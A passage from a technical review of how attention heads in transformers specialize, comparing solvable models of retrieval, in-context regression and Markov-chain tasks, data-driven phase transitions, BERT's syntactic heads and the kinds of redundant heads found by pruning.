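in units set by the learning rate. For strengths of 8 and 2 and a starting value of 0.001, the times are 1.1 and 3.8. Each mode stays almost invisible for a while, rises steeply and then levels off, so the network distinguishes animals from plants before it distinguishes birds from fish.

With a single weight matrix, the same data produce no such order. Every mode covers the same fraction of the distance to its final strength in a given time, about 63 per cent after one unit of time. The deep network learns in stages because it multiplies two matrices, and how fast one matrix learns a mode depends on how much of that mode the other already contains. In the retrieval task, each head has only one trainable vector, and the stages come instead from the shape of the loss near each saddle.

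Saxe and colleagues solved the whole course of training exactly for a linear network, assuming small starting weights, a low learning rate and uncorrelated inputs. They could do this because the modes do not affect one another, whereas each feature that softmax heads learn changes the curvature for the next. The order of learning in the linear network also doesn't determine what individual hidden units learn, because an arbitrary rotation can mix the units without changing what the network computes. A mode can therefore emerge suddenly even if no unit specializes in it.

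In linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, each head learns one direction, whereas softmax heads learn combinations of directions. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), one head becomes active during each plateau and learns the strongest direction not yet learned, while the others hardly change. The heads therefore learn directions in order of strength, as in the retrieval task.

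The choice of optimizer can remove the order altogether. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient flow in linear attention with spectral gradient descent, which makes each update to a weight matrix equally large in all the directions it changes. Under gradient flow, a head's alignment x with a direction of strength λ grows at a speed of about λ²x², so with equal small starting values, a direction of strength 8 begins its rapid growth sixteen times sooner than one of strength 2. In a simple approximation of spectral descent, each alignment grows at speed 1 until it reaches λ^(−1/3). The two directions therefore grow together, finishing at times of about 0.5 and 0.8, and the model learns all its heads at the same time. Sagitova and colleagues derived their sequence for SGD, so the variance rule may not carry over to transformers trained with spectral optimizers.

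## Which results hold in other models of attention

In the retrieval task, heads specialize in order of signal strength, but each head is a single vector and the task is one of many. Sagitova and colleagues compare their results with two other solvable models, in which attention learns regression from examples in its input. Another model, from 2026, uses sequences in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier tokens. Heads can specialize in all of these models, and they learn stronger signals first. The models differ in whether the heads first move together, what each head represents at the end of training, and whether surplus heads do harm.

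### Linear attention and regression from examples

In-context linear regression is a simple version of learning a task from examples. Each sequence contains N examples followed by a query. An example is an input vector x with D entries and an output number y, and the query is an input without its output. Within a sequence, every y is the dot product of x with the same hidden vector w. For instance, if the input (1, 0) has output 3 and the input (0, 1) has output −2, then w is (3, −2), and the correct answer for the query (2, 1) is 4. Each sequence has a new w, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

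Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, analyzed this task for a layer without softmax. Such a layer divides the scores by N and uses them directly as weights, so the weights can be negative or all zero. The inputs are normal random vectors with mean zero. Their covariance has eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D, which measure how much the inputs vary along D perpendicular directions. In the simplest version, head i has a key vector kᵢ, a query vector qᵢ and a single value weight vᵢ. If b is the average of y × x over the examples and x_q is the query input, then

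prediction = v₁(b · k₁)(q₁ · x_q) + … + v_H(b · k_H)(q_H · x_q)

A head can handle only one direction, because it reduces the examples to one number and the query to another. Regression in D directions therefore needs at least D heads.

Zhang and colleagues prove that training has 2^D kinds of fixed point, one for each set of directions the heads may have learned. From small starting weights, the model passes close to some of these points and learns one direction at a time, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In a simulation with four heads, 31 examples per sequence and eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss fell in four drops. The conditions for the fixed points imply losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 on successive plateaus and 0.14 at the end. With each drop, the key vector of another head turned toward the next direction. If training stops after m drops, the model fits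 the examples using only the m directions in which the inputs vary most, which is called principal component regression.

The fixed points are proved, but the path training takes between them is less certain because Zhang and colleagues derived it by assuming a particular form for the weights. This assumption reduced training to scalar equations, whose solutions closely matched their simulations.

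The three parts of a head multiply one another, so each grows at a speed set by the product of the other two. This is the reason for the growth speed of λ²x² mentioned earlier. From a small starting size x₀, a head's size at time t is approximately

x = x₀ / (1 − λ²x₀t)

With λ = 1, a head that starts at 0.01 reaches a size of 1 at time 99, when a head that started at 0.005 has only reached 0.0099. Once the first head fits the direction, little error remains to make the second one grow. In the retrieval task, growth near the saddle is exponential instead, so two heads that deviate from the average alignment by 0.01 and 0.005 keep that two-to-one ratio as they grow. The second head therefore also takes part in the split.

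Many theoretical studies merge each head's key and query matrices into a single matrix to simplify the calculation. In linear attention, this removes the stages, and the loss falls in a single drop. One merged matrix can hold all D directions, and when the initial weights are small, the matrices of all heads grow along the same combination of directions. The heads then compute nearly the same thing at different scales. Zhang and colleagues also trained softmax versions of both designs and again saw one drop with merged matrices and several with separate ones.

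Keys and queries in real transformers have more than one dimension but fewer than the token vectors. In the linear model, a head with keys and queries of this intermediate size has several key–query pairs that share one value weight. Zhang and colleagues found that this shortens some plateaus. This is probably because a head that has learned one direction already has a large value weight, so less growth is needed for it to learn the next.

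### One softmax head for each regression

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, kept the softmax and gave the heads several regressions to solve at once. In their simulation, each example paired a 30-entry input vector with three outputs, and the model had to predict all three outputs for a new query. Up to a fixed rotation of the data, the first output depended only on the first ten entries, the second on the next ten and the third on the last ten. Here, the signal strength λ of a task is the variance of its hidden coefficients. The example outputs may also contain noise.

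Under the paper's assumptions, two numbers describe what a head does for a task. The attention strength ω determines how much the head favors examples whose entries for that task resemble the query's. The output weight μ determines how much of the resulting average the head adds to the prediction for that task.

In each head, the relative growth rate of the attention strength ω is proportional to the output weight μ, and a larger ω makes μ grow faster. The heads also interfere with one another because they add overlapping noise to the same prediction. While all attention strengths are small, this interference lowers the relative growth rate of μ by about the same amount in every head, so it doesn't change their ranking. The head with the largest output weight for a task therefore extends its lead during a long warm-up. Then its attention strength rises quickly, the error on that task drops,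 and the other heads' output weights for the task fall almost to zero.

The main theorem states that the head that starts ahead on a task stays ahead and ends up with the same weights as the best single head trained on that task alone. In the paper's time units, the task emerges at about

T = φ√d_e / (λLω₀)

where d_e is the length of the keys, L is the number of examples and ω₀ is the starting attention strength. The factor φ is one plus the ratio of noise to signal. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and each task uses a third of the input entries. A task of strength 3 then has φ = 2 and a task of strength 1 has φ = 4, so the weaker task takes six times as long. The three tasks in the simulation had equal strength and no noise, so the formula gives them the same time and the simulation did not test this order.

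Dividing the tasks among heads lowers the error. With three equal tasks, no noise and 100 examples, the leading terms of the theory give a loss of 0.21 for three heads and 0.45 for the best single head, compared with a loss of 1 for always answering zero. As a head's total attention strength increases, its softmax weights become more uneven, and fewer examples contribute to the average. This limits how much attention strength a head can use, and a single head has to divide that amount among all three tasks.

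The theorem requires at least as many heads as tasks, long sequences and very small starting weights. It also requires every head's weights to line up with the boundaries between the tasks from the beginning, and one head to have a clear lead on each task. In the simulation, a different head led on each task. The symmetry between heads is therefore already partly broken when training begins. The theorem explains how training turns a small preference into a fixed role, but not how heads with arbitrary random weights would find the tasks. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention*, the quality of the solution depends heavily on symmetries of the starting weights.

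Chen and colleagues defend the restriction by showing that weights of this form come close to the lowest loss any single head can achieve. For several heads and equal tasks, they prove that the trained model's loss is within a constant factor of the lowest in a restricted class. Neither result shows that training from unrestricted initial weights reaches such a solution.

### Competition and cooperation in Markov chains

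In the regression tasks, the position of an example carries no information. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task in which position alone determines which tokens matter. The sequences are high-order Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next token depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens.

In the main example, the 12 preceding tokens form three groups of four. The rule that generates the data averages the tokens in each group, multiplies each average by a fixed matrix, adds the three results, and turns the sum into probabilities with a softmax. The matrices differ in magnitude, which makes some groups more important than others. An attention head can reproduce one group's contribution by spreading its weight over the four positions and applying that group's matrix through its value matrix.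 The intended solution uses three heads because each group needs its own average.

Yüksel and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and three heads on this task. After 60 steps, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. They call the first phase competitive, because the heads all learn from the same positions, and the later phase cooperative.

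To check whether the predictions changed along with the attention weights, the full model was compared with separately trained models that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. Its predictions first approached those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. The heads therefore learned each attention pattern together with its matrix.

For the theory, Yüksel and colleagues replaced next-token prediction with regression and reduced each group to a single position. Each head has a value matrix and one set of attention weights, which depend only on position. When attention is uniform and the value matrices are zero, every value matrix receives the same nonzero gradient, and the most important group's matrix contributes the most to it. As the value matrices start to resemble that matrix, attention shifts toward that group's position, which strengthens the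 resemblance.

If h identical heads initially favor no other pattern over the most important one, they provably all end up attending to that pattern's position, and each supplies 1/h of the required output. Nearly identical heads stay close to the path that identical heads would follow, for a time that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is their initial deviation from that path. For example, an initial deviation of 0.0001 stays below 0.01 throughout this time.

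### How the other heads compensate

When one head begins to leave the shared pattern, its value matrix changes before its attention does, because a softmax that gives almost all its weight to one position hardly responds to small changes in the scores. The head therefore starts to apply the second pattern's matrix while it still attends to the first position, which adds an error to the output. The other heads cancel this error by learning the negative of the same matrix.

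For example, let V₁ and V₂ be the matrices of the first and second patterns, both scaled to length 1, and suppose the first pattern requires an output of 3V₁ at its position. Three heads produce this output together, each with value matrix V₁. Now suppose the third head's matrix changes to V₁ + 0.5V₂ while 0.8 of its attention is still on the first position. The table shows what the heads contribute at that position once the other two have fully adjusted.

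| Head | Value matrix | Attention on first position | Contribution there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1V₁ − 0.2V₂ | 1 | 1.1V₁ − 0.2V₂ |
| 2 | 1.1V₁ − 0.2V₂ | 1 | 1.1V₁ − 0.2V₂ |
| 3 | V₁ + 0.5V₂ | 0.8 | 0.8V₁ + 0.4V₂ |
| Total | | | 3V₁ |

After the third head has moved away completely, the negative parts disappear and the first two heads each have a value matrix of 1.5V₁. Someone who examined only head 1 during the transition would find a component that only offsets head 3's error. Yüksel and colleagues saw the same negative components in a simplified transformer trained on the original next-token task, although they call the comparison qualitative.

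A further theorem shows that the departing head ends up representing only the second pattern. The proof treats the other heads as adjusting instantly and assumes that the departing head already favors the second pattern over the later ones, has already begun to lower the loss and never returns to the first position. The theorem therefore describes how a departure is completed but doesn't determine which head departs. The same argument covers later patterns, with one head leaving at a time. All these proofs use gradient flow on unlimited data and assume uncorrelated tokens and perpendicular target matrices of different sizes.

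### Equal starts, equal importance and less data

Yüksel and colleagues then varied the experiment by using a simplified transformer that had no layer normalization or residual connections and merged the key and query matrices. This had little effect on the stages. When the value matrices started at zero, smaller random initial attention weights slowed learning. When the attention weights also started at zero, the heads stayed identical, and the model learned only the most important pattern.

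The number of stages depended on the differences in importance. When each group's matrix was 1.5 times as large as the next, the model learned in three distinct stages. At a ratio of 1.3, it still learned in three stages, but they overlapped more. With equal importance, it learned in only two stages, first one pattern, chosen by chance, and then the other two at the same time.

In the retrieval task, the heads learn equally strong features all together, with no such first stage. This is probably because a head in that task can align with several equally strong features from the start, whereas the nearly identical heads in the Markov task share one attention pattern, which settles on a single group. The Markov heads can learn the remaining groups only after they separate, and two groups can then emerge at once because they are equally important.

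The competitive and cooperative phases also appeared when the researchers reversed the order of importance, so the heads do not simply learn the nearest tokens first. The phases also appeared with uneven weights within groups, more heads, and overlapping groups. Overlapping groups can allow more than one sparse solution, and the starting weights then influence which one the model learns.

Smaller datasets led to fewer stages. With 600 training sequences, the model attended to the two most important groups and gave almost no attention to the third, even after the value matrices had begun to fit noise in the data. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss (the error on data held back from training) therefore produced a simpler model that used fewer positions.

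### Why the models disagree

The table compares the three models with single-location retrieval. The row on linear attention refers to separate keys and queries.

| Task and attention | What breaks the symmetry | What sets the order | What a head represents | Surplus heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, softmax | Small starting differences and SGD noise, amplified at a saddle | Variance of the features | A combination of features | Add noise |
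| One regression, linear | Small starting differences, with the leading head growing fastest | Variance of the inputs in each direction | One direction | Harmless; their weights can be zero |
| Several regressions, softmax | A lead on each task in the starting weights | Signal strength and noise | One task | Harmless; their output weights shrink to almost zero |
| Markov chain, softmax | Small starting differences, after a shared phase | Size of each group's matrix | One group of positions | Harmless in the simplified model; heads can share a pattern |

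Whether the heads first move together depends on the initial gradient. In the Markov task, every value matrix receives the same nonzero gradient, and in the retrieval task a nonzero mean signal has the same effect. In linear attention with separate keys and queries, the gradient of each part of a head is a product of two other parts, which are also small at the start. No head moves much until one starts growing quickly, so there is no shared phase. The multi-task model also has no shared phase, because the heads' starting weights already rank them on every task.

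The number of small factors also affects the waiting time. In the retrieval task, halving the starting weights adds a fixed amount to the wait, about 1.8 time units at the growth rate of 0.375 calculated earlier. In linear attention with separate keys and queries, halving all the starting weights roughly doubles the wait, and so does halving ω₀ in the multi-task model. The conjecture that specialization time grows in proportion to log(√D/η) therefore cannot be assumed to hold for attention with separately trained keys and queries. In the approximation for linear attention, a run whose leading head starts half as large takes twice as long, however small both starting values are, so the relative difference between runs need not disappear as the starting values shrink.

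Merging the key and query matrices removes the stages in linear regression but not in the Markov task. In regression, one merged matrix can handle all directions, so the heads don't need to specialize. In the Markov task, the three groups need three separate averages, and a softmax head returns only one average per position whether or not its matrices are merged. Results from models with merged matrices can therefore mislead about specialization if a single head can solve the whole task.

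Heads learn combinations of features only in the retrieval model. This is partly due to the task, in which all the features mark the same token, so a head can use several of them to find it. In the regression and Markov tasks, each direction, task or group adds its own part to the answer, and different heads can supply different parts. The architecture also contributes, since heads in the retrieval task tended to learn single features under joint normalization.

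Results on surplus heads differ because the models differ in what makes a head useless. In the multi-task model, a head that doesn't help with a task is useless for it in every sequence, so training can remove it from that task with a constant output weight near zero. Sagitova and colleagues describe redundant components in both regression models as harmless in the limit. In the simplified Markov model, two heads with the same attention pattern and half the value matrix each produce exactly the same output as one head, so duplicates do no harm. In the retrieval model, which head is useful depends on the signs of the features, which change from one sequence to the next. The layer also averages all heads equally, a choice that Catteau and colleagues keep in their study of limited data. Even a trainable weight for each head would only partly solve the problem, because a constant weight cannot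 turn a head off in one sequence and on in the next.

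## Training time, amount of data and phase transitions

In the retrieval simulation with two heads, the heads began to separate after about 500 training steps, by which point they had been trained on 5 million sequences. In one-pass training every batch is new, so the number of sequences equals the number of steps times the batch size. A sudden drop in the loss therefore has two possible explanations, and the loss curve can look the same under both. Gradient descent may have needed that many steps to leave a saddle, even though far fewer sequences would have been enough to learn from. Or specialized heads may not be worthwhile with less data, however long training lasts.

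Runs with different batch sizes sometimes help to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of optimization. The rule that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider fitted to language models predicts that induction heads appear after 46 million tokens with 16 sequences per batch, but only after 407 million with 512. The second run reaches 46 million tokens after about 88 steps and still has no induction heads. That amount of data was enough for the first run, so the delay in the second must come mainly from optimization.

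A more direct method is to train on a fixed dataset until the loss stops falling, then repeat with datasets of other sizes. Catteau and colleagues applied this method to the retrieval task.

### Specialization at a fixed amount of data

They measure the amount of data by the sample complexity α = N/D, the number of training sequences divided by the token dimension. At D = 2,000, α = 3 means 6,000 sequences. For each α they look for the heads that minimize

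α × average training error + (λ/2) × sum of the squared lengths of the head vectors

The second term penalizes large weights, and the constant λ sets the penalty's strength, called the regularization. (This λ is unrelated to the learning coefficient and the other quantities called λ earlier.) Only the first term grows with the dataset, so more data weakens the penalty's influence. The minimizer depends on the data, the architecture and λ, but not on the path or duration of training.

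Catteau and colleagues then let N and D grow without limit while α stays fixed. In this limit, a phase transition is a critical value of α at which quantities such as the test error (the average error on new sequences) do not change smoothly. At a second-order transition these quantities are continuous but have a kink, and at a first-order transition they jump.

The penalty helps explain why some features require a minimum amount of data. The constant feature of the flipping signal has a nonzero mean, so a small alignment m with it lowers the error in proportion to m. The penalty grows in proportion to m², so the benefit exceeds it when m is small enough, whatever the dataset size. For the flipping feature, the benefit of moving the heads apart is also proportional to m². If the dataset is too small, the penalty outweighs this benefit at every small m, and the best alignment is exactly zero.

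### Three phases for the flipping signal

For two heads and a flipping signal, Catteau and colleagues distinguish three phases by the heads' alignments and the distance between the heads' vectors. The vectors in this table are simplified examples, whose three entries are the components along the constant feature, the flipping feature and a noise-only direction.

| Phase | Head 1 | Head 2 | Squared distance |
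|---|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Differentiated heads | (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, −0.5) | 1 |
| Specialized heads | (1, 0.8, 0) | (1, −0.8, 0) | 2.56 |

With strong enough regularization, only the first and last phases occur. To check this, the researchers trained two heads on sequences of ten tokens with D = 2,000, λ = 0.2 and signal strengths of 0.1 for the constant feature and 2 for the flipping one. They used L-BFGS, an optimizer that processes the whole dataset at every step, and ran each setting with ten seeds. They made the starting vectors perpendicular to both features so that neither head started with an advantage by chance.

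For small datasets, both heads learned the same attention pattern and became better aligned with the constant feature as α increased. Above the critical α, their alignments with the flipping feature grew continuously from zero in opposite directions, and the test error had a kink at the same point. The transition is second order in this model. The trained heads' errors and alignments matched the calculated values.

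The middle phase appears only with weak regularization, and it arises because a finite dataset contains accidental patterns. Even if the relevant tokens were pure noise with variance 1 in every direction, some direction would have a measured variance of about 4 in a large dataset with α = 1, and about 2.25 with α = 4, by a standard result on random matrices. Heads can lower their training error by splitting along such a direction, just as they would along a real feature. The split does not help on new sequences because they lack the pattern. A strong penalty prevents the split because the reduction in training error is too small to offset the added penalty on longer vectors.

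Catteau and colleagues observed this phase at λ = 0.065 and D = 6,000, with signal strengths of 0.5 and 2. As α increased, the two heads first moved apart while their alignments with the flipping feature stayed at zero, and they specialized only at a higher α. Different attention patterns are therefore weak evidence that two heads have learned different useful features.

Where the noise-fitting solution has the lowest training loss, it delays specialization until there is more data. At a fixed dataset size, reducing λ can first make identical heads specialize and then make them differ only in the noise they fit. Catteau and colleagues note that a similar solution, called memorization, is known from networks of ordinary hidden units.

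### Stronger features need less data

The Gaussian signal has no constant feature, so unspecialized heads learn nothing useful about it. Below the first critical α, the test error rises at first as the dataset grows, because the heads fit noise. Above this critical α, the heads align with the feature of largest variance, and each further transition adds the feature with the next largest variance. In the solutions Catteau and colleagues studied, the number of features learned is at most half the number of heads.

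The main example has four heads, five tokens per sequence, λ = 0.2 and feature strengths of 5 and 4. Training at D = 4,000 reproduced both transitions. When both features had strength 4, the heads learned them at the same critical α.

Heads learn features in this same order during training, but here the order does not depend on speed. If the dataset's size is between the two thresholds, the best solution does not include the weaker feature, and longer training cannot add it. Catteau and colleagues call this a statistical form of simplicity bias.

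The thresholds do not mark the point at which the data begin to contain usable information. The researchers also calculated the best possible predictor, which knows how the sequences are generated but has to infer the hidden features from the training data. It begins to detect a Gaussian feature of strength ν when

α > 1/ν²

For strengths of 5 and 4, this gives α = 0.04 and 0.0625, or 160 and 250 sequences at D = 4,000. The attention layer needs more sequences than this, so its thresholds also depend on the architecture, the loss and the regularization.

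The cascade also appears outside the retrieval task. Catteau and colleagues trained models to convergence on the Markov-chain task of Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, using fixed datasets and a very small penalty. With larger datasets, the models' predictions used more of the three position groups. This task is somewhat closer to language modeling because its tokens are correlated and the model predicts the next one.

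### The assumption behind the calculation

Catteau and colleagues derive the phase boundaries with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. They give every setting of the heads a probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), so a larger β concentrates the probability on the settings with the lowest loss. To describe a typical dataset, they need the average logarithm of the constant that normalizes these probabilities, which is hard to calculate. They instead average the constant's nth power, which amounts to studying n copies of the layer trained on the same data, and then extend the result from whole numbers n to n = 0. This gives a small set of equations for the alignments and for the dot products between heads.

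The last steps also assume replica symmetry, which means that any two copies are equally similar. This can fail if the good solutions form separate groups, because copies from the same group would resemble each other more than copies from different groups. Mathematicians have proved replica-symmetric predictions for convex losses, which have no separate minima, and for some other losses under specific conditions. The loss of softmax heads is not convex, so replica symmetry remains an assumption here and the phase diagram has not been proved.

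The simulations support the assumption in the cases tested, including the run at λ = 0.065. Catteau and colleagues still advise particular caution at low regularization, where the noise-fitting phase occurs and a more complicated calculation may be needed.

### How critical data and specialization time are related

In a suitable limit, one number determines both how much data the first feature needs and how long one-pass training takes to learn it. This number is C, the steepest downward curvature of the average loss at the saddle where all alignments are zero. Let M² be the sum of the heads' squared alignments with the strongest feature, and suppose they split in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Close to the saddle,

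average loss ≈ constant − (C/2)M²

The heads therefore split at the rate C, and by the earlier estimate of the waiting time, the specialization time τˢ is roughly log(√D/η)/C.

For a fixed dataset, suppose the training error equals the average loss over all sequences. The quantity to minimize becomes

constant + (λ − αC)M²/2

While αC is smaller than λ, any small alignment raises this quantity, and the heads stay at zero. When αC exceeds λ, zero is no longer a minimum. The critical value is α = λ/C, so the two rescaled quantities have the same limit:

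τˢ / log(√D/η) → 1/C

critical α / λ → 1/C

For this version of the retrieval task, the expansion of the loss given earlier leads to

C = ν(L − 1)(L − 2) / (HL³)

With L = 5 tokens, H = 4 heads and a strength of ν = 5, C is 60/500 = 0.12, so the critical α is about 8.3λ, or about 83 for λ = 10. At that λ, the coefficient of M² is (10 − 9.6)/2 = 0.2 when α = 80 and (10 − 10.8)/2 = −0.4 when α = 90.

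Catteau and colleagues halve the loss, which changes the unit of time but not the training process, so their growth rates are half those of Sagitova and colleagues. In Sagitova and colleagues' earlier analysis, the same heads have a growth rate of 0.24 and a rescaled specialization time of 4.2 instead of 8.3. With D = 5,000 and η = 0.001, the predicted wait is 47 units of effective time in the earlier analysis and 93 in the later one.

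The formula for the critical α holds only when λ is large and α grows in proportion to it. The dataset is then so large that the heads do not fit its noise, and the training error matches the average loss. At λ = 0.2 the formula would give a critical α of 1.7, but the derivation does not justify using it there. The formula also covers only the first feature, because learning that feature changes the curvature for the next one.

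To test the relation at finite size, the researchers used a single feature of strength 8, two heads, five tokens, λ = 3, D = 5,000 and η = 0.001. Here C is 0.384 and 1/C is 2.6, so the critical α is about 7.8, or 39,000 sequences, and the specialization time is about 29. They compared ten runs of gradient flow with heads fitted to five datasets at each size. Specialization occurred close to the predicted value on both rescaled axes.

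The critical dataset contains a fixed multiple of D sequences, whereas one-pass SGD needs somewhat more than order D log D to specialize the heads, so the relation does not equate the numbers of sequences. For a fixed λ and a very large D, a one-pass run has therefore processed more than the critical amount of data well before its heads separate. At that point, the saddle is delaying them. Even so, a feature with half the strength needs twice as much data in the large-λ limit and, in the idealized dynamics, takes twice as long to learn, provided the heads learn it first.

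### When the data suffice but training fails

Catteau and colleagues could compare the calculated minimizer with training because their optimizer found it in the cases they tested. In other models with interchangeable parts, optimizers find the minimizer less reliably. As Catteau and colleagues recount, Schwarze and Hertz had already shown in *Generalization in a large committee machine* (1992) that committee machines, which are networks of interchangeable hidden units, go through specialization transitions as the amount of data changes.

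Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, calculated such a transition for networks with a large number K of hidden units. A solution with specialized units first appears when α/K, the number of examples per input dimension and hidden unit, reaches about 7.17. It becomes the best solution at 7.65, which is 765,000 examples for a network with K = 100 units and D = 1,000 inputs. The transition is first order, so the best predictor's error and its alignment with the hidden features change abruptly.

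They then compared the best predictor with approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of the weights. Up to the transition, the algorithm matches the best predictor. Beyond it, the algorithm stays at the unspecialized solution although a better one exists, so its learning curve doesn't show when there is enough data for specialization. If specialized units appear in an experiment only above a certain amount of data, a better training method might need less.

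### A jump in the formation of copy heads

Even a single head can undergo a phase transition as the amount of training data grows. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied one head that copies the previous token, which is the first component of the induction mechanism. The input is a sequence of random tokens, and the correct output at each position is the token before it. The researchers calculated which attention pattern is most probable given P training sequences and a preference for small weights, instead of following the head through training. The possible patterns reduce to mixtures of equal attention to all tokens and attention to the previous token only.

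By default, a softmax head attends equally to all tokens. In the main example, this remains the best pattern until P reaches about 300, when the best pattern jumps to copying. The transition is first order, unlike those in the retrieval model.

A simplified version of their formula explains the jump. When data are scarce, the benefit of attending to the correct token grows roughly with the square of its attention weight, while the penalty grows with the square of the score that produces this weight. The table gives the values for a sequence of 25 tokens in which every token except the correct one has a score of zero.

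| Weight on correct token | Score needed | Cost (score squared) | Benefit (rise in squared weight) | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.008 | 115 |
| 0.50 | 3.18 | 10.1 | 0.248 | 41 |
| 0.80 | 4.56 | 20.8 | 0.638 | 33 |

A strong preference for the correct token gives more benefit relative to its penalty than a slight one. As the amount of data increases, a strong preference becomes worthwhile first, so the best attention pattern jumps from no preference to a strong one.

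Linear attention behaves differently because its weights can all be zero. With very little data, the head ignores the sequence. At about 23 sequences, it begins to attend equally to all tokens, which is a second-order phase transition. From around 320 sequences, it shifts gradually toward copying, without another phase transition. The softmax head needs less data for long sequences. Its threshold grows roughly as L log²L with the sequence length L, whereas linear attention needs about L^1.5 × V^0.5 sequences, where V is the vocabulary size.

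Lavie and colleagues checked the predictions by training networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and by randomly sampling weights, favoring those with low loss. The results of both methods closely matched the theory. For linear attention, they selected the Adam runs that reached the best minimum, but with softmax all runs reached it.

According to the copy-head theory, a first-order transition gives no warning, since nothing measurable changes much before the jump. This matters for predicting new abilities, but it does not apply to softmax attention in general. Softmax heads in the retrieval task specialize through second-order transitions, probably because heads can split along a feature in either of two equally good directions, so the best alignment can grow continuously from zero in both. Copying with softmax lacks this symmetry. The copy-head theory also assumes independent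 random tokens, a correct answer at every position, a very large model dimension and strong regularization.

Analyses of training time cannot easily settle whether a transition is sharp. Lavie and colleagues point out that a phase transition and a gradual change can both have a well-defined timescale, so calculating how long an induction head takes to appear does not show which of the two occurred.

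### BERT on datasets of different sizes

BERT's syntactic heads emerge abruptly during training, and Catteau and colleagues tested whether these heads also depend on the amount of training text. They trained BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, from random weights on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. Each sequence had 128 tokens from books or Wikipedia, and each larger dataset contained the smaller ones. They hid the same words on every pass, because hiding different words each time would have added to the data.

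The researchers trained every model for 10,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or about 43 passes over the largest dataset and 2,560 over the smallest. For each run, they used the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 2,048 held-out sequences. This method, called early stopping, limits overfitting, and they used it instead of tuning an explicit penalty. They repeated the experiment with five seeds.

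The attachment score measures syntactic attention by counting correct grammatical links, as in the earlier study of BERT's training. On 1,000 annotated newspaper sentences, the best single head's score rose sharply over a narrow range of training dataset sizes. The validation loss also changed abruptly in that range.

Early stopping could have confounded training time with dataset size again, because models trained on small datasets overfit sooner and so stop sooner. To check this, Catteau and colleagues followed models trained on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences for 15,000 steps. The drop in loss that accompanies syntactic attention occurred only when the dataset was large enough, so it was the lack of data, not early stopping, that prevented the change. The rise with dataset size also appeared at learning rates from half to four times the original, although the critical size can shift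 with the learning rate under early stopping.

In BERT, the four most frequent grammatical relations, including the link between a verb and its subject, emerged at the same dataset size rather than in a cascade. This does not contradict the retrieval model, since nobody has measured how strong each relation is as a signal. The overall attachment score depends on a single best head, so a rise shows that a syntactic head has formed but not how the other heads specialized.

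No experiment on a finite model can prove a phase transition, because a finite system's curve can be steep and still smooth. The scores varied more between seeds near the rise, as expected near a second-order transition, where systems become very sensitive to small disturbances. But any steep curve would also produce more variation if its position shifted slightly between runs. Catteau and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with models of several sizes, adding an explicit penalty and training to convergence. If the change is a phase transition, the rise should become steeper in larger models, but researchers would first have to find out what replaces D when they compare datasets for a full transformer.

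## What makes a head redundant

To find out what the less specialized heads in a trained model do, researchers prune (remove) them and measure how much worse the model performs. A head can be redundant for at least four reasons, and pruning one head at a time does not show which one applies.

### Four kinds of redundant head

| Kind | Role in the intact model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Contributes much the same as another head | Compare the two heads' outputs on the same inputs |
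| Inactive head | Adds almost nothing on any input | Measure the size of its output |
| Backup | Contributes little, or even works against the answer, while another head is present | Remove both heads, and measure the backup with and without the other head |
| Input-dependent head | Helps on some inputs and is useless or harmful on others | Remove it and score each type of input separately |

A test for duplicate heads has to compare their outputs, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves every attention score unchanged. According to *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026), early pruning methods scored each head in isolation and so could not account for overlap between heads. With these methods, two duplicates can both look dispensable even though the model needs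 one of them.

For example, suppose a model chooses between two possible next words. A softmax turns its final scores for them, called logits, into probabilities. Two duplicate heads each add 3 to the logit of the correct word, and the other word has a logit of 0. The correct word has a probability of 0.998 with both heads, 0.953 with one, and 0.5 with neither, so accuracy stays perfect until both heads are removed.

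When one of two redundant heads is removed, the other's output stays the same if it is a duplicate and changes if it is a backup. Removing both heads does not by itself distinguish the two cases, since in either case it reduces performance more than the two separate removals combined. Heads in the same layer read the same input, so removing one cannot change another's output. A backup must therefore be in a later layer than the removed head.

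Attention weights alone don't reliably show whether a head is inactive. A head can attend strongly to one token and still add almost nothing if that token's value vector is close to zero. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) therefore scores heads by their value vectors and outputs as well as their attention weights, then tests the scores by switching off all the heads they mark as inactive at once. A head with a large output can also be redundant, because a constant could replace it if it adds the same vector on every input.

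The retrieval task is designed so that a head's usefulness depends on the input. In the three-token example with a negative flipping feature, using head 2 alone would cut the loss from 0.28 to 0.01, but head 1 is usually better when the feature is positive. Average accuracy may not reveal such heads, since it stays the same if removing a head spoils ten answers and corrects ten others. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) removes one head at a time from four layers of a language model and avoids this problem by recording which of 500 mathematics problems the model still solves.

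### The pruning experiments of 2019

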